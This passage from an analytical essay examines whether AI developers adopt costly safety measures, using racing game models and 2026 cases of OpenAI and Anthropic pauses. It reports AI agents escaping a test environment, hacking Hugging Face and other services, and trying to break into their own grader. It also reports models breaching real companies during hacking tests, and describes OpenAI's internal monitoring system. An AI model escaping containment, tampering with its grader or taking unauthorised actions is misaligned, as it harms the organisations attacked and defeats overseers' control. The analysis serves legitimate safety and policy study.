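In an invented example, with figures in billions of dollars, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 90%, the shared loss is 500, and the second player gets nothing. A player will deploy a system worth 40, although it expects to lose 24, because it expects to lose 50 if its rival deploys first. The race begins once the system is worth about 11, but deployment isn't profitable in expectation until the system is worth 67, or 122 for the two players together. If the shared loss doubles to 1,000, these profit thresholds rise to 122 and 233, but the race still begins at 11.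 The range in which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region", therefore widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on what a player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares going first with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the player in the example would get 0 instead of −24, and it would wait. Tan contrasts his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first. So the two models differ mainly in whether the rival's restraint is still possible.

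A player that believes it is more cautious than its rival can make the race worse. If it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, it sees a further gain of 50 from going first, because that would prevent the more dangerous system from being deployed. With the figures above, it would deploy even a worthless system. Both players can believe this about each other, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the more reason they have to hurry.

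Tan's players are closer to rival states than to companies selling similar products. In the two-company example, a company's own accident happens only if its own system fails, so the company still counts the $100 million it saves by preventing one. That saving would drop out of its decision only if the same disaster would happen whoever deployed. Tan's result also depends on the winner taking almost all of the prize. In the example with a shared loss of 500, Tan's formula implies that if the second player got 45% of the value, the players would wait to deploy until it was worthwhile for the two of them together.

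### When competition favours safety

Tsoy makes the opposite assumptions in his model of firms that build on one provider's language model. The firms sell ordinary services, and each suffers lost reputation or fines for its own accidents. His example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Extra safety work costs money but doesn't make the model less useful, so a firm doesn't lose customers by being safer.

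In this setting, competition pushes firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs per sale, so it can sell more. Some of those extra sales come from rivals, so they are a gain for the firm but only a transfer within the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, with three firms whose products have a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical, a small cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm as to the industry. If doubling the safety data halves the losses that more data can prevent, each firm's model has about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the firms' joint profit.

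The invented example gives a similar result if customers prefer the safer product, so that a lone adopter gains $60 million of business instead of losing it. Its break-even cost is then $160 million, but if both adopt, each still breaks even at $150 million. If the safeguard cost $155 million, both would install it and each would end up $5 million worse off than if neither had. In this example, customers' preferences determine whether rivalry encourages or discourages safety.

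More competition can lower safety even when firms spend more on it than is best for their joint profit. Each new firm also reduces the others' profits, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from preventing accidents. Under the same assumptions about similarity and data, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's chosen safety level by about 38%.

The provider is the part of the model more relevant to a frontier developer. It bears no accident costs itself and recovers only part of the value of its safety work in fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it recovers half. Its safety work can fall short by more than that. If the value of its data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount, and the firms add safety training of their own, the provider does a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. But its work helps every customer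 at once, so with enough customers it may do so much that the firms do none.

Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower the fees but leave the level of safety work unchanged. This assumes customers find it hard to switch, because otherwise the providers would compete until they made no profit. He also still assumes that safety work doesn't make the AI less useful. Because his economic model excludes catastrophic risk, it covers only smaller errors that become rarer as developers add training data. Customers notice such errors and firms lose money from them, so it is unsurprising that markets reward preventing them.

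### Whether cheaper safety lowers risk

In the two-company example, making the safeguard cheaper never does harm. At worst, nothing changes until the cost falls to $40 million. But those companies can only adopt the safeguard or reject it. Real developers may also respond to a safety improvement by building more powerful systems or releasing them sooner. A company that halves the chance of an accident per release and then releases twice as often runs about the same yearly risk as before.

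The model behind *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) represents a company's options as a curve showing the highest level of safety it can achieve at each level of performance. A breakthrough in safety raises the curve, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. It can instead accept more risk per system in return for better performance, and competition gives it a reason to. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, calls this risk compensation. Its everyday examples are seat belts and bicycle helmets, whose users take somewhat more risk but usually keep most of the safety benefit. It warns that the benefit can disappear completely in a race between companies.

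The exception is a company that already performs about as well as is practical. It can't turn a safety improvement into more performance, so any such improvement makes it safer. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at careless companies, which have already pushed performance to the limit, while a moderately careful company can still use the gain to increase performance. For careful companies, only large improvements are sure to help.

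In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough even increases the total risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, this requires a breakthrough that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race, a combination it considers highly unlikely in practice. On the other hand, the group notes that the model ignores the possibility that safety research itself helps developers build more powerful systems, in which case even careless companies could use the gain.

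These models show that risk compensation can happen, but they don't measure how large it is. A similar effect can also favour safety. Redwood Research notes that when research makes systems more capable, a reasonable developer, which weighs safety against usefulness, may give up some of that gain to make them safer.

Safety research might also raise risk because only careful developers use it. The argument is that a new safeguard slows the companies that adopt it, while reckless companies ignore it and pull ahead. Their better systems then attract more investment and help build the next ones, so their lead grows until the least careful companies have the most powerful systems.

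This argument works best against research that uncovers new and expensive precautions. Research that makes a known precaution cheaper has the opposite effect on the race. If a careful company would have installed the hypothetical safeguard even at $300 million a year, cutting the cost to $120 million gives it $180 million a year to spend on keeping up, while a reckless company that never installs safeguards saves nothing. The argument also assumes that the companies' positions depend heavily on safety spending, but a lucky discovery or a better product might matter more.

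If careful developers risk falling behind, an obvious response is to help them, for example with cheaper computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examined when this works in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines each developer's chance of winning a fixed prize. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a further loss on every developer. The number θ measures the strength of the trade-off. Raising performance by 1% lowers safety, meaning the odds of avoiding a disaster, by about θ%, so a high θ corresponds to a high safety tax.

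Making computing cheaper for everybody can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. Let α and β be the percentage gains in safety and performance from using 1% more computing on each. Multiplying the computing used on both by c multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ), so more computing raises the risk if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with α and β both at 0.5, which makes the threshold θ = 1. If θ is 1.5 and a developer with a 10% risk doubles its computing for both, its risk rises to 11.7%. If θ is 0.5, the risk falls to 8.5%.

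Subsidising only the careful developer can also fail because a rival that cares less about disasters cuts corners to keep up. The careful developer may not be able to make up for the added danger. If the subsidy goes to the less careful developer instead, its lead lets it spend more on safety, while the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less careful one is safer in many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried.

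When developers differ instead in how hard they think safety is, helping the careful one is reliably better only if the difference is very large and no one but the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A big enough subsidy to either developer also improves safety, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can focus on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed, since a developer that valued further performance for its own sake would keep trying to improve it.

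Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of these claims mathematically, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each claim held. The developers in the model also value safety only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that wanted safety for its own sake might spend a subsidy differently. Still, the model gives a reason to ask how a rival will respond before helping a careful company stay ahead.

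### The race to the top

A careful developer might also change what its rivals want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, the frontier developer he runs, tries to do this. Many recruits join because they admire one of Anthropic's responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls the process a "Race to the Top".

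In the two-company example, this would work if the safeguard won the adopter enough staff. Suppose a company that adopts alone gains recruits worth $90 million a year, and its rival loses the same amount. The lone adopter is then $10 million better off instead of $80 million worse off. The rival's gain from holding out falls from $110 million to $20 million, less than the $30 million it would get by adopting too, so both adopt. If the recruits were worth less than $80 million, neither company would adopt.

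Amodei's account is the most direct evidence here that a safety practice can benefit the company that adopts it by helping it hire, but he heads a company that benefits from a reputation for responsibility. He doesn't say what the practices were, what they cost, or whether rivals did more than show interest. An inexpensive practice that recruits like would spread this way even if an expensive one did not.

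Amodei also admits that although a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to the essay in his newsletter, thezvi, considers this a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, Mowshowitz doubts that it justifies trying to lead.

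Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt, which is that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice because they have to fit the company's culture. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to the people they are trying to hire. He still thinks the effects are usually good, because rivals end up adopting useful practices, even if for a mistaken reason. But a rival might drop a practice if it discovered that few recruits really cared about it.

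## Costly measures that AI companies took or dropped

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow work on their most capable models. If developers adopt only safety measures that pay for themselves, these delays must either have benefited the companies or been too brief to count as lasting adoption. Both companies had dropped costly commitments before then, so their record is also evidence of when such measures fail.

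### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems when a group of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) adds that the agents tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

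OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

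On 7 August, tests of an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

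The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was at the critical level but that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI's new monitoring system may be a more lasting cost. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it watches. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company will not bill customers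 for this. OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra in public use and warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work.

Leike guessed that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI's figure is twice that, but it applies only to the monitored work. If that work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the overhead would be 2% of the total. Much of the monitoring covers internal training and testing, where it doesn't make the product slower than a rival's.

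On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. By early October the company had also stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. That report came too early to show how long the stop would last. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice than the two-week pause in August, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model.

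Some restrictions applied only to OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because it had failed in ways that earlier tests missed. Later that year, chief research officer Mark Chen reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematics that could break encryption. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the instruction and that its other cryptography work continued.

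If the report is right, the encryption rule mostly protects people outside the company, since a broken encryption method would endanger almost everyone who uses the internet. The rule may also let a competitor get ahead. On the day the report appeared, Anthropic published four papers on a branch of cryptography that Chen's instruction covered. Unreleased Claude models had helped find the results, which Anthropic said had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

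### Anthropic's slower schedule

In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its work after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests.

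According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause.

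On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay and said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

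Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to safety and security, after already moving dozens. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they include some of the company's senior technical leaders, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the delay, but "far from all" of it.

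Another new rule slows the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic will not use a frontier model for research into making models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommends that legislation require every developer to wait at least 60 days, more than four times as long. One would expect this gap if the fear of falling behind limits what a company does alone.

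Anthropic also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the programs that detect misuse, and it limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests. Scripps News reported that Amodei called these delays "costly". They did not keep new products off the market for long, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic has only partly kept a commitment that Amodei made in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI later made a similar commitment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. But Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. If he is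 right, the companies adopted the measure but made it less burdensome by weakening it.

### Two commitments that did not last

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to this amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

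Leike, one of those leaders, had written about alignment taxes two years earlier. He complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for future ones. That could explain why the team's work lost priority, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the team's requests without withdrawing its public promise.

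The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI backed away from a commitment that was likely to become easier to keep as the company grew. It had promised 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023, so if its computing had increased tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total.

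Internal politics seem to have mattered too. Kahn's sources said the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it computing power when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start.

Three years after its pledge to the Superalignment team, OpenAI accepted a monitoring overhead that was also 20%, though of a much smaller base. The monitoring system runs alongside the work it checks, whereas the team had to request chips and compete with other projects for them. The monitoring also guards against something that had just happened, while the team was studying systems that did not yet exist. Either difference could explain why the monitoring got its computing power and the team didn't.

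Anthropic once committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for developing dangerous models, to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued in the revised policy, quoted by Axios, that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

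According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a LessWrong post, the revised policy still requires a company with a lead to delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up the lead. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, choosing only as much safety as its lead allows. The rule also limits the commercial cost of a delay, because it never requires Anthropic to fall behind a rival.

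Anthropic's explanation is about what rivals would do, not lost profit. A company that would lose business by pausing has an obvious reason to find this argument convincing, but the argument could still be correct. Lawfare explains an earlier failure to pause in the same way. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

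The companies' stated policies were a poor guide to what they did in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted democratic governments, not companies acting alone, to determine the rules and safeguards for AI. OpenAI paused some of its own training within two months. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it postponed its next model in November.

### How much the delays cost

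OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Amodei claims Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz partly accepts this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

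These costs may be small for a company that had just raised $81 billion by selling shares. If each of 100 reassigned employees costs Anthropic $2 million a year, the total is $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of the money raised. If the delayed model would have added $20 billion a year to sales, a six-week delay would cost $2.3 billion in sales, or just under 3% of the money raised. The $2 million and $20 billion figures are guesses chosen to show the scale. Even if they are several times too low, Anthropic could afford the delay. The measures would then be viable in the loose sense that Anthropic has the money for them, whether or not they earn it back.

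Losing ground to rivals could matter more. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

On the other hand, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make about as much progress as it previously made in 92 weeks. A company can therefore announce a substantial delay and still advance faster than it did the year before, though this doesn't protect Anthropic's lead if its rivals have sped up as well.

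Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They might have risen for some other reason, but shareholders seem unlikely to have expected the delay to seriously harm the company.

### Why the companies accepted the cost

The companies may have accepted a loss for the sake of safety, but other explanations are possible. Each explanation implies something different about what the companies will do next.

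| Reading | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The companies accepted a real loss for safety. | Forecasts from before the decision show a net loss, and the company keeps the measure when a rival catches up. |
| The price was too small to matter. | The company drops the measure when it becomes more expensive or money runs short. |
| The measure protected the company's reputation or helped its case for binding rules. | The company prefers measures that outsiders can see, and loses interest when attention fades or the law is settled. |
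| An accident had raised the private return. | Companies that feel no threat of an accident don't adopt the measure, and those that did adopt it relax as the accident recedes. |

Both companies had reasons to care about their reputations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. It says they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Slowing down may help a company keep staff who make such a request.

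Anthropic's summer pauses do not fit this reading well. The company began them before it told the public, and in the meantime it said that its most capable models did not require a pause. A company looking for praise would probably have announced them sooner. The November delay fits better, because Amodei presented it as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law.

OpenAI also linked its measures to regulation. In its newsletter issue *Pacing our model development*, the company asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had just started similar monitoring itself. The rule would make its rivals bear the expense too, so OpenAI would no longer be at a disadvantage. OpenAI could support the rule for this reason and also believe that it would prevent harm.

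A developer that hopes for a binding rule can treat its early losses as an investment. In the invented example of two companies and a $120 million safeguard, a company that adopts alone loses $80 million a year, but each gains $30 million a year if both adopt. If one company adopts alone for a year and persuades lawmakers to bind both, it then recovers its loss in a little under three years. If lawmakers never pass the rule, it loses another $80 million each year until it drops the safeguard.

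The explanation that accidents prompt safety measures fits OpenAI's conduct best. OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack as one of its two reasons for slowing down. David Robinson, who led the company's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that it fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The attack did little direct damage, but it may have changed how likely OpenAI thought a worse one was.

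Such a change of belief could lead the invented developer to adopt its safeguard without becoming any more willing to lose money for safety. The developer thought that the yearly chance of a serious accident was 2%, so halving the risk saved it $100 million a year, far less than the safeguard's $300 million cost. If a minor accident convinces it that the chance is really 6%, halving the risk saves $300 million, and the safeguard breaks even as long as no customers leave.

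Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei said that no incident prompted it. However, he had argued in September that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. One company's accident can therefore raise the return that other companies expect from safety. The attack cannot explain why Anthropic moved the 150 engineers to security work, because according to Nolan that move began in April, before the attack.

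Documents written before each decision would distinguish between the interpretations better than explanations published afterwards. The most useful would be forecasts of lost sales, estimates of the risk with and without the measure, and the original release schedules. Outside evaluators with enough access could check them. Anthropic's conduct in January 2027 will also be informative, especially if a competitor has overtaken it by then and Anthropic's own safety work is still behind schedule.

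### Google's releases and the limits of voluntary restraint

KTVU reported that on 18 September Google disclosed an accident of its own, in which its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. Yet Rojas wrote on 3 December that Google and OpenAI had kept up frequent model updates. This suggests that an accident alone does not make a developer stop releasing products, and that Anthropic delayed without any assurance that its main rivals would wait.

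Google's releases are weaker evidence about how much it spends on safety. Rojas describes its updates as incremental, and they may have carried little risk. Anthropic also released models in November while delaying the next generation, so a company can keep releasing products and still hold back more dangerous work. Outsiders also might not know if Google had paused some of its training, since Anthropic paused some of its own for weeks before saying anything.

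The voluntary pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. OpenAI's first pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks had only begun when Amodei announced it. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20% began only in the summer of 2026, but it could last much longer than the pauses because OpenAI requires monitoring for training and testing its strongest models with tools. Both companies kept selling their existing models and continued smaller research projects throughout.

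Judging by these cases, a rich developer will accept a delay of several weeks, or a noticeable overhead on its riskiest work, when it has recently seen its own or a rival's models do something dangerous. This is evidence against the belief that competition rules out every expensive measure, but it doesn't refute the strict claim that developers adopt only what pays for itself, because the private return on these measures is unknown and may have exceeded their cost. In none of these cases did a developer bear a heavy net cost for years while its rivals refused to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

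## Cheap measures that went unused

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the delays of 2026 even though they were expensive. They and many other companies have also left much cheaper measures unused. Those cases test the other half of the belief, that developers adopt a safety technique once it costs little enough.

### Pressure and inconvenience

Buck Shlegeris has proposed a simple model in which a developer uses a reliable alignment technique if the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the company's leaders or employees, among others. He thinks the same kinds of pressure explain why companies spend money on animal welfare or reducing environmental damage.

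A safety technique can be inconvenient for many reasons other than money. Shlegeris imagines one that requires engineers to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python, which most AI researchers use. The resulting AI would be just as good, but the engineers would have to rebuild their tools, and he expects a company to be extremely reluctant to adopt the technique. He also thinks AI researchers find it annoying to work with human labellers and so underuse techniques that depend on them. Techniques that need a team of independent critics are inconvenient because the company then has to take their criticism seriously.

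In this model, making a technique cheaper reduces only one part of the inconvenience of adopting it, and if nobody is pressing for the technique, the rest is enough to stop it. Shlegeris would be surprised if companies ignored fairly easy measures because they didn't care, since he thinks people worried about AI could persuade almost any developer if they put enough resources into it. But somebody still has to persuade the developer, even when a measure costs almost nothing.

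A measure that would save a company money can also go unused because the person who would carry it out has little reason to do so. Suppose the invented developer could check, before every test of its models' hacking skills, that the test computers have no connection to the internet. The checks would cost $1 million a year and prevent accidents that would cost an average of $5 million a year, so they are commercially viable, with a net saving of $4 million a year. But the manager who runs the tests would lose half a day each week to the checks and get no credit for the accidents they prevented. Unless someone above her asks for the checks, she may never start them.

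### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

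| Signed | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average was 53%. (The paper also gives lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI, but its averages match the ones in the table.)

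Some of the promised measures were probably expensive, such as protecting model weights from theft, on which companies scored an average of 23%. Others were cheap. For example, the companies promised to pay outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, and to include those systems in any reward programme they already ran for ordinary software bugs. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. Salesforce cited its existing reward programme as evidence that it had kept the promise, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Adding that would have taken one sentence, but the company would then have to pay rewards, find staff to read the reports, and decide what counts as a flaw in a system that by nature sometimes gives bad answers.

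The indicators on public reporting allow a closer comparison because they all measure whether a company publishes information about its models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported their safety evaluations. A table of safety results costs about as much to publish as a table of capability results, so publishing costs can't explain the gap. The cost of running the evaluations might explain part of it, but there is also less demand for the results, since customers ask what a model can do and few ask how it failed a safety test.

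A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise privately and still scored zero. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. This lack of public evidence makes the results on weight security less reliable, because companies have good reason to keep their security secret. It matters much less for reward programmes, which only work if outsiders know about them.

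The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Pressure from fellow members may have helped. But the members are large companies that build leading models, so they also had more staff for the work and more journalists watching them.

### Late reports and low grades

Developers have sometimes released models without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025 and published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told TechCrunch that it had already done the safety testing and considered the release experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

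If Google had already done the tests, it only had to write them up, which is little work compared with training a model. Publishing could still be expensive if it delayed the launch. In the invented example, each day of delay costs $3 million, so waiting a week for two employees to write the report would cost $21 million. A developer can avoid most of that cost by writing the report while it tests the model. OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing suggests another drawback. If a company publishes a full report on a minor model, people may expect one for every model after that.

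The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of practices. For its summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

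Several practices in the index cost very little. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, which explains how employees can report safety concerns and how the company will protect them. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details or published related material. Only Anthropic had published both its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model before each conversation) and a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI had published only the description, xAI only some of its prompts, and the other six companies neither. These documents are cheap to publish because a company that uses a system prompt has already written it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of theirs while competing at the frontier, which suggests that the commercial harm is small.

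These measures may also have hidden drawbacks. A published prompt may help rivals copy a product or help users get around its restrictions. A whistleblower policy that works will produce complaints, and some of them will be accurate and embarrassing. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

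The grades are less reliable than the individual findings. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could decline both and still be careful. The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. They relied mostly on public documents, so like Wang and colleagues, they couldn't always tell whether a company was doing little or just not disclosing much.

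### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into at least one real company during a test of its hacking skills. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests should have run in isolated environments with fictional targets, but a configuration error left the internet accessible. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside firm that helped run the tests. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, during tests by the security startup Irregular.

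KTVU reports that Google's Gemini got into one of its three targets by guessing passwords, and into the other two by finding passwords and other credentials in a public repository. KTVU doesn't explain why the model could reach real companies, so Google's case is weaker evidence of a neglected check.

Anthropic and Meta seem to have lacked a reliable check that the isolation worked. A test computer can try to contact an outside address before each run, and if it gets an answer, the run doesn't start. This takes seconds and requires no new research. It would have caught a connection that someone had left open by mistake, but it would probably not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke out of an isolated environment.

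For a while, Anthropic also neglected to look through its own records. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, so it took nine days at most to go through 141,006 runs in which a model could have got onto the internet. It found six in which a model had reached a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500.

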